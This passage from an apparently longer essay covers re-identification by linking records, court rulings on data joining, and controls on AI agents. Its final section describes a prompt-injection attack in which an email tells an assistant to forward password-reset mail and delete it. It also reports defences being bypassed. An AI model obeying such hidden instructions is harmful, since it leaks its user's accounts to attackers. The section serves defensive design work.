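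The department argues that the public should get accurate statistics and that noise had damaged confidence in them. Its spokesperson gave no examples of indiscriminate noise when a reporter asked for them. Still, the policy has a real argument behind it, because users can see that a table has age bands or a blank cell, whereas a noisy count looks exact even when it isn't.

The main argument against the ban is that it leaves statisticians only methods that publish less. In a 2026 statement on computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog, experts accept that coarsening and withholding work for most national totals, but say they failed for detailed local and industry data, which is why statisticians developed noise methods. Kansas has 33 counties with fewer than 4,000 people, according to APDU, and even county figures there may be hard to publish. APDU adds that rounding can distort figures more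 than modern noise methods do, so the ban doesn't guarantee accuracy. John Abowd, who led the Bureau's adoption of differential privacy as its chief scientist, told NPR that most political mapmakers would probably find coarsened redistricting data unusable.

APDU says that even critics of the 2020 differential privacy methods have deep concerns about the ban. The ban does, however, prevent the Census Bureau from replacing the American Community Survey, its large annual survey, with fully synthetic data. Steven Ruggles warned in 2025 that such a replacement was a bigger threat to data quality than differential privacy, according to Beecher Local's *Census Bureau plans 2030 count as 2020 lawsuit continues* (2026).

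The survey was also the first major product to be delayed. On 4 August the Bureau announced that it could no longer say when it would publish the 2025 one-year results, because it was still looking for methods that complied with the order. The Census Project's *Over 100 Incredibly Diverse Organizations Write to Lutnick Critical of Delay* (2026) reports that more than 100 organisations wrote to the Commerce Secretary about the delay. In a notice to journalists (Census Bureau, 2026), the Bureau then scheduled the results for 29 October, less than three months after that announcement, and its press kit gives the same date. The Bureau plans to finish moving the survey to the new methods by 2029, and to release trial data for the 2030 census in mid-2027.

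*How Will Methodology Restrictions Affect Demographic and Economic Data?* (Jarosz, Lee and Dick, 2026) reports that the Bureau's acting director, George Cook, said the law still forbids publishing data that would let someone re-identify people, including by reconstruction, despite the ban. Coarsening can meet that standard if the Bureau publishes far fewer figures, because an attacker then has fewer counts to work with. But the Bureau loses the running total and will instead assess risks case by case. Unless each assessment covers all the related tables together, the Bureau could repeat the mistake of 2010.

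The order also makes controlled access more important. Outside researchers who use a federal research data centre may still publish results protected by added noise, with a disclaimer that the views are their own. Jarosz and colleagues expect more researchers to need these centres as public data loses detail. They also report worries about the centres' cost and long queues.

### What agents lack

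The clues about the nurse are on the open web, so nobody controls them the way an agency controls its records. An agency also knows its users and can make them wait. The person running the agent may have given a search company only an email address, and a check that takes months would end ordinary searching.

A differential privacy budget works only if one party counts every answer about a person, but a user can spread questions over several search companies, so no single company sees them all. A search company also couldn't protect the rowing club's list of coaches by adding noise to it, because the user can open the club's own page.

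The comparison works better for services that hold a closed collection of records, such as a face-search company, a data broker or a business whose agent works on its own customer files. These services can identify their users, record every query and refuse some. They could also use the separation principle. In the InferLink tests, for example, a separate matching service could have joined the two tables and passed on the result without names, and the agent could still have done the ordinary analysis. Software can apply a similar idea by basing an agent's permissions on what it has already read.

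However, separation helps only when the user doesn't need the name. A researcher studying night shifts doesn't need to know who the nurses are. Someone checking whether an account is impersonating a friend does need the identity, and so does someone who wants to harass a nurse. For those requests, a service has to judge the user's purpose, as the committee does in a research project, but with much less time and information.

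Agencies combine controls on linkage with other protections. They remove names, group ages and drop columns before a vetted researcher enters the room, and they check the results afterwards. We therefore cannot tell from their experience how much protection controlling linkage provides by itself. Their experience supports using several layers of protection, including altering the data.

AI agents may weaken that layer. Agencies have long treated some data as anonymous because identifying people would take too much work. Thees and colleagues think this assumption is shifting now that AI agents can name people from location data for a few dollars. According to Jarosz and colleagues, the Census Bureau's leaders have acknowledged that AI makes re-identification risk harder to model. An agency can respond by publishing less or by moving more data into research centres, but it can't recall tables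 already published.

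## What have courts decided about joining records?

Courts have ruled on joined records since at least 1983. The main decisions concerned censuses, police databases, search engines, face recognition and drug marketing, and none involved an AI agent.

Constitutional rights mostly restrain governments, so a company or a private person may usually join records unless a statute forbids it. In the United States, the company may also have its own constitutional right to use the data. The user who sends an agent after the nurse is a private person, so decisions about police and census offices apply to that user only by analogy.

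### When the state joins records

In 1983 West Germany planned a census that would ask every resident about their job, home, main source of income, religious membership and journey to work. Anyone who refused to answer could be fined. The census law let officials use the answers for more than statistics. Local authorities could compare them with the civil register (the official list of residents) and correct the register. Statistical offices could send individual records, without names, to ministries and town planners.

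Germany's Federal Constitutional Court suspended the census in April 1983, and the government had to wait until 1987 to hold a modified one, according to Deutschlandmuseum's *Stop the census! Badge*. The court's *Judgment of the First Senate of 15 December 1983* (1983) voided only the clauses on comparing and transferring the answers. It left all the disputed questions in place, though it required extra safeguards for asking them. The museum therefore overstates the ruling when it describes it as striking down the law.

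The court held that people have a right to "informational self-determination", which lets them decide, in principle, who learns and uses facts about them. A legislature can restrict this right through a clear law that serves an overriding public interest. The court reasoned that a fact's sensitivity depends on what else it can be linked with, which is also the argument about quasi-identifiers. Since computers could now link almost anything, officials could no longer assume that any fact was insignificant.

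The court concluded that the census answers alone could not produce a profile of someone's personality. It would have judged the census differently if officials could link the answers to other agencies' files, or if the state had given everyone a single identification number that made such links easy. The government could have joined records it already held instead of giving people a questionnaire, but the court did not consider that a milder measure.

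The court struck down the transfers to ministries even though names would have been removed, because the records would still have included addresses and officials could easily have worked out whose they were. It upheld a clause that let statistical offices give researchers records without names or addresses, reasoning that scientists are generally not interested in the individual.

Forty years later, police in the state of Hesse were searching across previously separate databases with hessenDATA, which runs on software from the US company Palantir. They used it thousands of times a year, according to *Legislation in Hesse and Hamburg regarding automated data analysis* (2023), the Federal Constitutional Court's summary of its ruling on the practice. Hamburg had a nearly identical law that its police had never used. Both states allowed the analysis for preventing serious crimes in general,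 without requiring signs of a specific danger.

The Federal Constitutional Court (2023) treated the analysis as an intrusion separate from the original collection of the data, because joining files can produce knowledge that none of them contained. German law already limited the purposes for which police could reuse data, but the court noted that this principle came from a time when people did most of the linking and could only do a limited amount. Software removes that limit. The court accepted that preventing serious crime was a legitimate aim and that no gentler method would work equally well. It objected that the two states had set almost no limits on the data or the methods, while requiring very little before the police could use them.

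The court also explained how a legislature can make such a system more or less intrusive.

| Design choice | Less intrusive | More intrusive |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the data | Files the same police force collected | Social networks, intelligence services |
| People included | Suspects and their close contacts | Anyone who appears in a police file |
| How data gets in | An officer adds files for each search | Automatic inclusion, or an internet connection |
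| Starting point | Known facts about a case | A search for unusual statistical patterns |
| Result | Simple matches, or dangerous places | A machine's estimate of how dangerous a person is |

The police may use a highly intrusive system only to protect something like life or liberty, and only when they can point to an identifiable danger. A less intrusive system needs less justification. The ordinary limits on reuse may be enough if the system reveals only what the police could realistically have found more slowly without automation.

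That last rule bears on a common defence of AI agents, that a person could have done the same work. This defence would not be enough under the German test, because a police force would have to show that its officers could realistically have done the work. It might be able to show this for one account, but hardly for 10,000.

Two other parts of the court's reasoning would apply to agents. The court said that police data must be labeled, because officers cannot respect limits on reuse without knowing where a record came from and why it was collected. It also assessed the two laws by what they permitted, and gave no weight to the argument that software capable of unlimited analysis did not yet exist.

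Hamburg's provision became void immediately. Hesse could keep using its provision until 30 September 2023 under stricter conditions. The police had to suspect that someone had committed a particularly serious offence and expect similar ones that would endanger life or the state. They had to record their reasons each time and leave out data from sources such as phone surveillance and undercover officers.

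### The police laws that followed

The court had rejected the two laws but not the technique itself. Bäuerle (2026), in *Neues Spiel, neues Glück*, describes a wave of legislation after the ruling in which other states and the federal government created their own powers. Baden-Württemberg is paying about 25 million euros for Palantir's software under a contract with no exit clause, according to heise online's *Baden-Württemberg decides on the use of Palantir*.

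It is disputed whether the new laws comply with the ruling. The Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte (GFF), the civil liberties group behind the 2023 case, challenged Hesse's replacement law in June 2024 and Bavaria's law in July 2025. Its record of the litigation, *Information and resources on automated data analysis*, lists both complaints as pending. In February 2026 the court declined to hear a third complaint, against North Rhine-Westphalia. That state had rewritten its law a few months earlier, and its police may still use Palantir's software.

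GFF objects that Hesse's replacement law still lets the police analyse data about people with no connection to a crime. The Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association that supports the Bavarian complaint, told the court in 2026 that Hesse's law leaves unclear what data and methods the police may use. It added that today's language models could not meet the legal requirements because they make too many errors and their results are hard to reproduce. Both groups are campaigning against these laws, but other lawyers have made similar criticisms. Bergemann and Kinz (2026), in *Die Analyse vergisst nichts*, find it hard to understand why lawmakers have made so little use of the options the court gave them, above all the option to leave some datasets out.

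Botta (2026), in *Verfassungswidrige Superdatenbank*, thinks the debate starts too late in the process, because the police can copy their files, including records of victims and witnesses, into one permanent pool before anyone runs a search. Botta argues that creating the pool is itself an intrusion and that the laws are unconstitutional because they don't limit what goes in or how long it stays. If that is right, rules about individual searches are not enough, because the records have already been joined.

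The federal government wants similar powers for its own police. The Bundesrat (2026), the chamber that represents the German states, received a bill that describes automated analysis as a central component of handling growing volumes of data. Köver (2026) reports in *Sachverständige halten Gesetzentwürfe für verfassungswidrig* that at a parliamentary hearing in September, almost every expert from outside the police wanted changes. One of them, law professor Markus Löffelmann, called automated analysis probably the most powerful instrument lawmakers had had to decide on in 25 years.

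The package would also let federal police search the internet for a face. The vice-president of the Federal Criminal Police Office told the hearing that officers could use an outside service such as PimEyes instead of collecting the pictures themselves, which the EU's AI Act forbids. Köver objects that such services break the same rule. Limiting which records the state may join does little if the state can buy the combined result from a company.

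### An undisclosed risk model and a single number

The Dutch government used a system called SyRI to look for benefit and tax fraud. It linked files on matters such as work, housing, debts and benefits under coded identities, applied a risk model, and restored the identities only of people the model had flagged. This resembles the separation principle statistical agencies use, but the purpose was to investigate the people flagged.

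In 2020 The Hague District Court ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights (*SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights*). Its main objection was that the government would not disclose the risk model, so neither the court nor the people affected could check how it worked. The court did not hold that agencies may never link files to find fraud. Privacy First, one of the organisations that sued, reports that several cities, including Rotterdam, had already stopped using SyRI in 2019 and that the government did not appeal.

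In *Ople v. Torres* (1998), the Philippine Supreme Court considered the kind of single identification number that the German judges had warned about. A presidential order would have given each resident a reference number, backed by biometrics, so that government agencies could link their records. The court struck the order down, partly because only Congress could create such a system and partly because the order didn't specify who could see the data or what they could do with it. Congress passed a law for a national identity system in 2018, so in the Philippines, as in Germany, the state could link records once it had legislated for it.

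### The compiled record

Some disputes are about collecting facts that are each already public. In the 1970s and 1980s, an American journalist and the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press asked the FBI for its criminal record summary on Charles Medico. A state commission had linked his family's company to organised crime, and the company had won defence contracts, allegedly with the help of a corrupt congressman. The FBI held such summaries on more than 24 million people, drawn from arrests and convictions that anyone could, in principle, look up at the relevant courthouse or police station.

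The US Supreme Court ruled in 1989 that the FBI could withhold the summary. It saw a "vast difference" between scattered records that a person might find after a diligent search and a computerised summary held in one place. The court said the scattered records had "practical obscurity". They were public, but finding them took so much effort that people could reasonably expect most of their past to stay out of view. The court added that the Freedom of Information Act exists to show what the government is doing, and that a private citizen's criminal record shows very little about that.

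Later decisions extended the idea. In 1994 the court let federal agencies withhold employees' home addresses from trade unions, even though many of the addresses were in telephone books. In 2016 a federal appeals court reversed its earlier position and let the government withhold police photographs of people awaiting trial, partly because the internet now keeps such pictures available indefinitely.

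These rulings allow an agency to refuse to release a compilation, but they do not stop anyone else from making one. Commercial background-check companies sell much the same information from court records. Practical obscurity also depends on how much effort it takes to gather the records. The Supreme Court protected it in 1989 by keeping the FBI's summary closed, so a requester had to search courthouse records instead. If an AI agent can search those records online in minutes, keeping the summary closed protects much less.

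### Searching by name

A European case went further by putting a duty on a private company. In 1998 the newspaper *La Vanguardia* printed two official notices about an auction of property belonging to Mario Costeja González, who had social security debts. Twelve years later, a Google search for his name still returned them. He complained to the Spanish data protection authority. It let the newspaper keep the pages because a ministry had ordered their publication, but it told Google to remove the links.

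In *Google Spain* (2014), the Court of Justice of the European Union found that a search on a person's name produces a structured overview of their life from facts that otherwise could not have been connected, or only with great difficulty. It therefore treated the list of results as a separate use of personal data, for which Google was responsible. Google had to remove a link on request if the information was inadequate, irrelevant or out of date, unless the public had a stronger interest in finding it, for instance because of the person's role in public life. The newspaper page in the case stayed online and could still appear in searches for other words.

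The EU rule on delisting search results is one of the few rules on combination with a long record of use. Google reported in early 2018 that people had asked it to delist about 2.4 million web addresses and that it had removed 43% of them. By 2019 the number of addresses in requests had reached 3.2 million. A thousand requesters accounted for 16% of the requests. Google decides each request first, and a person it refuses can go to a regulator or a court. In 2019 the Court of Justice held that EU law does not require Google to delist worldwide, so links delisted in the EU can remain available to users elsewhere.

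Differencing can also reveal who asked for a page to be delisted, by comparing search results instead of published totals. Minhui Xue and colleagues showed in 2016 that an outsider can search for an old news story with and without the names that appear in it. If the story is missing only when the search includes one particular name, that person probably asked for the removal. They worked out who had made the request for 80 of 283 delisted news pages.

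The more serious weakness for the nurse is that the rule covers only searches for a person's name. An agent trying to identify the nurse would start from known facts, searching for rowing coaches and hospital staff, and a removal that applies only to searches for the nurse's name would not affect those results.

### The key that links the records

An ordinary search can't link two photographs of the same stranger on different websites. Face-recognition software can link them by turning each face into a list of numbers, called a faceprint, and finding faceprints that nearly match. The company Clearview AI copied billions of photographs from the web, computed faceprints for them and sold access to the result. A customer uploads a picture and gets back similar faces with links to the pages they came from, which often include a name.

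Since 2008, Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act has required private companies to get written consent before recording a person's faceprint, which can be used to link photographs of that person. The Act restricts this means of linking photographs but does not forbid anyone to view or republish a public photograph.

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) sued Clearview under the act in 2020. Clearview argued that it was a search engine for public pictures and that the First Amendment protected its work. A state judge in Chicago rejected that argument in 2021 and let the case go ahead. She accepted that Clearview's activity had some connection with speech, but held that Illinois could require consent because the state was regulating how Clearview took faceprints, regardless of the message the pictures conveyed.

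The case settled in May 2022. Clearview agreed to permanently stop offering its database to most private companies in the United States, and to stop selling to any public body in Illinois, including the police, for five years. It could still sell to federal agencies and to police elsewhere. In March 2025, a federal judge approved a settlement of a separate group of lawsuits. Clearview had too little money to pay damages the usual way, so the people whose faces it had used received a claim on 23% of the company's value. This arrangement gives the victims an interest in the company's success, and more than 20 attorneys general objected to it.

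An Illinois statute thus changed what a company could sell nationwide, which is strong evidence that regulating the key that links records can work. However, the settlements bind only Clearview, and no appeals court ruled on its First Amendment defence. The approach also requires a distinct key, such as a faceprint. A model that matches a writer's hometown, degree and hobbies to a staff page uses no such key, and a law requiring consent before anyone compared such facts would cover a great deal of ordinary reading.

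### Combining data across one company's services

In February 2019 Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, ordered Facebook's owner, now called Meta, to ask for users' consent before combining their Facebook data with data from Instagram, WhatsApp and millions of outside websites and apps. Meta had made accepting this combination a condition of using Facebook. The authority treated the practice as an abuse of a dominant position, since users had no comparable alternative.

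Meta appealed, and a German court asked the Court of Justice whether a competition authority could rely on data protection law. In *Meta v Bundeskartellamt* (2023) the Court of Justice said it could, provided it cooperated with the data protection authorities. The court also rejected most of Meta's other grounds for combining the data. Combining it might help personalise the service and its advertising, but Meta would have to show that it could not provide the service otherwise. Users had to be able to refuse the combination and still use Facebook, "if necessary for an appropriate fee".

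Meta withdrew its appeal in 2024. By then it had introduced an accounts centre where people can choose which of its services share data, and the Bundeskartellamt closed the case that October, five and a half years after its order.

The European Union had meanwhile turned the same idea into a general rule in Article 5(2) of the Digital Markets Act, which applies to "gatekeepers", a small group of very large platform companies such as Alphabet, Amazon and Meta. A gatekeeper may not combine personal data from one of its main services with data from its other services, or from other companies, unless the user has been given a specific choice and has consented. If the user refuses, the gatekeeper may not ask again for the same purpose within a year. This rule comes closer than any other law to regulating combination itself, because it applies even when the company obtained each set of data lawfully.

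Enforcement has been slow but has had some effect. Meta responded to the new rules by giving Europeans a choice between a free version that combined their data and a paid subscription without personalised advertising. In April 2025 the European Commission fined Meta 200 million euros because users had no free option that relied on less of their data. In December 2025 the Commission announced that Meta would offer such an option from January 2026.

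The rule could matter for personal assistants. The expense-report agent in TOP-Bench combined a calendar, an address book and a search history to infer that its user was looking for a new job. If a gatekeeper ran all those services, it would probably need the user's consent to join them. But someone who wants an assistant to handle their expenses is likely to agree, and consenting in advance does little to settle which conclusions should reach a manager. The rule would not help the nurse, because the clues in that case are held by unconnected organisations.

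### A US ruling against limits on the use of data

The strongest contrary decision comes from the US Supreme Court. American pharmacies record the doctor's name, the drug and the dose when they fill a prescription. They sold these records, without patients' names, to companies such as IMS Health, which combined them into reports on what each doctor prescribed. Drug manufacturers bought the reports so their sales staff would know which doctors to visit and what to say.

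Vermont passed a law in 2007 restricting the use of records that showed which drugs each doctor prescribed. Unless the doctor agreed, pharmacies could not sell the records for marketing, and drug manufacturers could not use them for marketing. The state said it wanted to protect doctors' privacy and keep down the cost of medicines. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the U.S. Supreme Court struck the law down by six votes to three. Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote for the majority that creating and passing on information is speech under the First Amendment. He concluded that Vermont had burdened that speech because of its content and who was speaking, since researchers, insurers and the state could still use the same records.

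The three dissenting justices considered the law an ordinary regulation of business. They pointed out that governments often limit what a company may do with data it holds only because the law requires it to, and they feared the decision would put many such rules in doubt.

*Sorrell* is a serious obstacle for an American law that forbids joining records for one disfavoured purpose, but less of an obstacle for a broad law. The majority suggested that Vermont would have had a stronger case if it had allowed disclosure only in a few well-justified circumstances, as federal rules on medical privacy do. A legislature that tries to spare lawful users by targeting only the harmful use therefore makes its law more vulnerable. The Illinois law survived its first test partly because it requires consent for a faceprint regardless of what the company wants to say with it.

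A law that barred people from publishing what they had pieced together from public sources would face an even harder test in court. Still, a federal judge did block such a publication in *United States v. Progressive* (1979).

### Merged databases in the US government

American law restricts how federal agencies join their records. The Privacy Act of 1974 generally forbids an agency to disclose a person's records without consent, with exceptions, including one for the agency's own staff who need the records for their work. A 1988 amendment covers computer matching, in which agencies compare files to find people who are claiming benefits wrongly. Agencies must sign a written agreement before matching files, and must check a match independently before they cut off anyone's payments.

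In early 2025, staff of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a group President Trump had set up to cut spending, sought access to the Social Security Administration's records, which include bank details, earnings and medical evidence for almost everybody in the country. Two trade unions and a pensioners' group sued. A federal judge in Maryland found that DOGE had not explained why its staff needed to see identifiable records. With narrow exceptions, the judge limited the staff to anonymised records while the case continued.

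On 6 June 2025 the Supreme Court lifted that restriction in a short unsigned order, letting the DOGE staff see the records "in order for those members to do their work". The three liberal justices would have refused the government's request. The court cited the general factors for suspending a lower court's order but did not explain how they applied, and it did not decide whether the access complied with the Privacy Act, so the order is weak authority on what the law permits. It was still decisive in practice, because a later ruling cannot make people forget what they have read or retrieve any copies they have made.

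Later events lend some support to the trial judge's caution. In January 2026 the Justice Department corrected its earlier statements to the court, disclosing that DOGE staff had shared Social Security data through an outside server that the agency had not approved. One of them had signed an agreement with a political advocacy group that wanted to analyse state voter rolls, although the agency had found no evidence that any data reached the group.

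Lawsuits over other efforts to join records have had mixed results. The Department of Homeland Security expanded a system for checking immigration status so that states could look up voters in bulk against Social Security records. In November 2025, a judge declined to halt the expansion while a challenge by the League of Women Voters continued. The same month, another judge suspended the Internal Revenue Service's policy of giving taxpayers' addresses to immigration officers.

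A judge in California first stopped immigration authorities from using data from Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, in the states that had sued. In December 2025 he let them have basic details such as addresses and dates of birth, but not health records. The ruling follows the traditional idea of sensitive data, which treats a diagnosis as private but not an address. It offers limited protection against linking records, because addresses and birth dates are what an agency needs to match one file with another.

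These were early rulings on whether to stop a practice while a case went on, and they depended on particular statutes. None established a constitutional right against having one's records joined, like the one the German court recognised in 1983.

### Why *Carpenter* is mostly about getting the data

Writers on surveillance often cite *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) for the idea that many small facts can together reveal a person's life. Investigators of a series of robberies had obtained records from Timothy Carpenter's mobile phone companies that gave 12,898 approximate locations over 127 days. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that obtaining at least seven days of such records is a search under the Fourth Amendment, for which the police generally need a warrant.

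The majority was concerned that accumulated location records can reveal a person's family, political and religious ties, and that obtaining them is far cheaper than having officers follow somebody. The government argued that the records were too imprecise to place Carpenter at a robbery until investigators combined them with other information. The majority replied that a search is still a search even if the police have to draw an inference from what they find.

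But the warrant requirement applies when the police obtain the records from the phone company. The decision does not govern what the police may do with two files they already hold lawfully, which was the main question in the case from Hesse. It also does not restrict private companies. An appeals court later upheld Carpenter's conviction anyway, because the investigators had relied in good faith on the law as it then stood.

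### Who can identify whom?

European data protection law applies only to personal data, meaning information about an identified or identifiable person, so its scope depends on what information people can combine.

The Court of Justice set out the basic test in *Breyer* (2016). German government websites stored the internet addresses of their visitors. Only a visitor's internet provider could connect an address to a name, but the government had legal ways to obtain the name through the authorities, for example after a cyberattack. The court ruled that this made the addresses personal data when the government held them. It also said that a means of identification is not "reasonably likely" to be used if the law prohibits it or if it would take disproportionate time, money and work.

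*OC v Commission* (2024) is similar to the nurse's case. The EU's anti-fraud office published a press release about a researcher in Greece without naming her. It gave her nationality and the approximate size of her grant, and said that she was young and that her father worked at the same university. A journalist worked out who she was and published her name. The General Court, the EU's lower court, decided that the press release did not contain personal data, because readers needed outside information to identify her. The Court of Justice overturned this decision. It held that a person is still identifiable if readers can find the outside information without disproportionate effort, and here it was on the web.

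In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), the same court considered two organisations that held the same comments but had different means of identifying who wrote them. After a Spanish bank failed in 2017, the Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency that handles failing banks, invited shareholders and creditors to comment. It replaced their names with codes and sent some of the comments to the accounting firm Deloitte, which had no access to the list matching codes to people. Several commenters complained that nobody had told them Deloitte would receive their comments. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU bodies, agreed.

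The Court of Justice held that coded data is not automatically personal data for everyone who has it. The comments were personal data for the SRB, which held the list. They might not be personal data for Deloitte if the safeguards prevented it from identifying the authors, including by combining the comments with other information. The SRB's duty to tell people about recipients depended on its own position when it collected the comments, so the fact that Deloitte saw only codes did not remove that duty. The court sent the remaining issues back to the General Court. Two months later, the European Commission proposed writing a version of this relative test into the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law.

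Under this test, a new tool can change the legal status of files a company already has. A firm that stores pseudonymous forum posts and has no realistic way to name the writers might treat the posts as anonymous. If it can run an agent that names many of the writers for a few dollars each, the cost no longer makes identification unlikely, and data protection duties would probably apply. A contract that forbids the firm to link the posts could count in its favour, though perhaps only if somebody enforces it.

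The person who uses the agent to identify the nurse may have no duties under the GDPR. The regulation does not apply to purely personal or household activities, and a private quarrel may fall within that exception as long as the user keeps the name to themselves. The exception probably stops applying if the user posts the name publicly, because the Court of Justice held in *Lindqvist* (2003) that publishing on the open web is not a household activity. The exception does not cover companies that provide the means of processing data for personal use, so the firms that run the search engine and the model still have duties under the GDPR even when the user has none.

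## How would a control at the combination point work inside an agent?

A company that runs an agent can put software between the model and its tools. The software allows each tool call the model proposes, blocks it or asks a person to decide. The company is then in a similar position to the staff of a research data centre, who control which records enter the room and which tables leave it. But engineers designed most existing checks for a different danger, in which an outsider turns an agent against its user.

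### Limits on combining abilities

The outsider uses prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in something the agent will read. A language model receives its user's request and the pages it retrieves as one stream of text, and can't reliably tell whose instructions to follow. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Simon Willison (2025), the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", describes an attack on an email assistant. In an email to the user, the attacker asks the assistant to forward the user's password reset emails to the attacker's address and then delete them. The assistant reads the email as part of its ordinary work and may obey it.

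This theft requires an agent that can access private data, read content an attacker could have written, and send information out. Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta" and advises users never to give one agent all three abilities. A company can remove one of them from its own product. Willison reports, for example, that ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode limits outgoing network requests. But no vendor can protect users who connect tools from several suppliers themselves.

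Unlike filtering out hostile text, removing an ability doesn't require anyone to recognise the attack. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and related attacks. They got past most of them more than 90% of the time, although the original tests of the majority had found almost no successful attacks, according to Willison's *New prompt injection papers* (2025).

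Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the trifecta into a broader design rule. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- A: it processes input that an attacker could have written
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- C: it can change something or communicate with the outside world

An agent that needs all three properties should not act without supervision, such as a person's approval. Meta's example is an email assistant, which a developer could make safer by removing or restricting one of the properties. The assistant could read mail only from trusted senders, which removes A. It could work in a test environment with no real data, which removes B. Or it could send new messages only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft, which restricts C. An agent's properties can also change during a session. For example,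 it could browse the web first, then lose the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems.

Property C covers more than theft, since an attacker might also want an agent to delete files or place orders. Willison welcomed this but soon added that Meta's diagram wrongly marks the pair A and C as safe. For instance, a hostile web page could get an agent to post abuse on a public forum without using any private data. Making an exception for that pair would spoil the rule's simplicity.

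The nurse's case falls into the same gap. The agent reads forum posts and web pages, which gives it A, and sends a message, which gives it C. All the clues are public, so it doesn't have B, at least if it writes from a new, empty email account. It therefore satisfies the Rule of Two. Meta acknowledges that the rule isn't enough to prevent several other dangers, including agents that make an attacker more capable.

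### Rules that depend on what the agent has already done

A rule that depends on an agent's history can let the agent send email until it has read something confidential, while a fixed permission either allows email or blocks it, regardless of what the agent has read.

An early rule of this kind comes from finance. In 1989 David Brewer and Michael Nash described the Chinese Wall model, for consultants whose firms advise competing companies. The model groups companies into classes of competitors, and the files a consultant has already read determine which others they may read. Suppose two oil companies are in one class and a bank is in another. A new consultant may read any company's files. After reading one oil company's files, the consultant may still read the bank's, but not the other oil company's.

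The model also forbids a consultant from writing to one company's file after reading confidential data from another's. Suppose one consultant has read the files of the first oil company and the bank, and a colleague has read those of the second oil company and the bank. Without this rule, the first consultant could copy the first oil company's secrets into the bank's file, where the colleague could read them without breaking the reading rule. The restriction is very strict, since a consultant who has read two companies' confidential files can no longer write to either.

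A business could use the reading rule to keep an agent from opening both a table of anonymous customers and a table of names. This would have stopped the unrequested matches in the InferLink tests, but it would also have blocked any analysis that needed both tables.

Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, extend the idea to any sequence of actions. They call the steps an agent has taken its path, and call their rules "policies on paths". Before each new step, software outside the agent evaluates every rule. They write rule number j as a function:

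π_j(A, P_i, s\*, Σ) → [0, 1]

| Input | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A | The agent's identity and registered details | A reporting assistant, rated high risk |
| P_i | The path so far, with the type, input and output of each of its i steps | It read the customer database |
| s\* | The proposed next step and its input | Send this email to an outside address |
| Σ | A record shared by all the organisation's agents | Another agent has read the merger files |

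The result is the probability that the proposed step would break the rule. The same inputs must always give the same result, so an auditor can reproduce the decision.

A Chinese Wall rule returns 1 if the agent has read data from one side of a barrier and now proposes a step involving the other side, and 0 otherwise. The rule needs the shared record because one agent can read restricted data and pass it to another. Other rules return values between 0 and 1. If files have sensitivity levels up to 5 and the most sensitive file an agent has read is level 2, a rule against leaks would return 2/5, or 0.4, for any message leaving the organisation.

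The software then combines the results into one score:

v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)…

With results of 0.4 and 0.5, the score is 1 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7. The organisation decides which scores let a step through, which pause it for approval and which block it.

The probabilities are the weakest part of this proposal. There is no evidence that a message sent after reading a level 2 file has a 40% chance of breaking a rule, and Kaptein and colleagues say that calibrating such numbers is the central open problem. The formula also treats the rules as independent, though the same file may trigger several of them. Twenty rules that each return 0.05 give a score of 0.64, which could block a step that no single rule would block. The paper reports no experiments, and two of its authors work at Kyvvu, which is developing this kind of software.

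Its comparison of existing controls is valid even without the probabilities. Ordinary permissions use only the agent's identity and the type of action, so they can't express a rule such as "no outside email after reading the merger files". An instruction in the prompt can express that rule but can't enforce it, because the agent may ignore the instruction.

### Labels that travel with the data

Information-flow control labels each piece of data by origin and sensitivity, and checks the labels before allowing the data to be moved or used. This can be more precise than a rule based on what an agent has read. Once the agent has read a confidential file, such a rule treats all the agent's later emails alike, even one that uses nothing from the file.

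*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) explains how labels combine. One kind of label records who may read a piece of data. If Ann, Bob and Carol may read one document, and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may read something that draws on both. A second kind records whether the data is trusted. Anything the agent derives from an untrusted source is also untrusted. Before a tool call, the software compares the labels with the tool's policy. For example, an email tool might accept a text only if every recipient is allowed to read it.

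This check could have stopped the TOP-Bench expense report that revealed to a manager that the user might be looking for another job. Suppose the manager may see the user's calendar and work expenses, but only the user may see the search history. A report that draws on all three gets a label that allows only the user to read it, so the software won't send it to the manager. The software doesn't have to recognise the inference about the new job, which is the hard part of checking a finished answer. Lahjouji and Colaco recommend information-flow control to builders who can adopt only one advanced protection. In their survey, it is the only mechanism that covers both leaks from combining sources and inferences across sessions.

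The same label also blocks a report that mentions only the cost of lunch. Nobody can yet track precisely which inputs influenced which part of a model's answer. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) explains that software must therefore assume that the answer carries the labels of all its inputs. Restrictive labels then spread as the agent works, a problem called label creep.

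Kolluri and colleagues use a looser policy for outgoing messages, which also allows a message if no untrusted text influenced the decision to send it. The expense report could pass, since the user asked for it and text from outsiders might not have influenced the decision.

CaMeL, a system published by Debenedetti and colleagues in 2025, reduces label creep by dividing the work between two models (described in Girrens and Wang, *SPA*, 2026). Suppose a user asks an agent to pay an invoice. A planning model sees only the user's request and writes a short program to find the invoice, extract the amount and account number, and make the payment. A second model reads the invoice and extracts those values, but it can't call tools or change the program. As the program runs, CaMeL records where each value came from and who may receive it, and checks these records against the payment tool's policy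 before making the payment.

Instructions hidden in the invoice can't add a step, because the planning model never reads them. A false account number could still get through as an ordinary value, so the policy might require the number to come from the user's list of suppliers. The design works best for predictable tasks, since the planner has to prepare for every possibility in advance. It works poorly for identifying someone, because each search usually depends on the results of the last one.

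Databases can track data more precisely than models can, because a database can work out which stored records contributed to each row of a result. *Data Flow Control* (Summers and Wu, 2026) uses this to enforce rules on how records may be combined. For example, a hospital may let a doctor see both customer profiles and health records but forbid joining them by customer number without a consent record.

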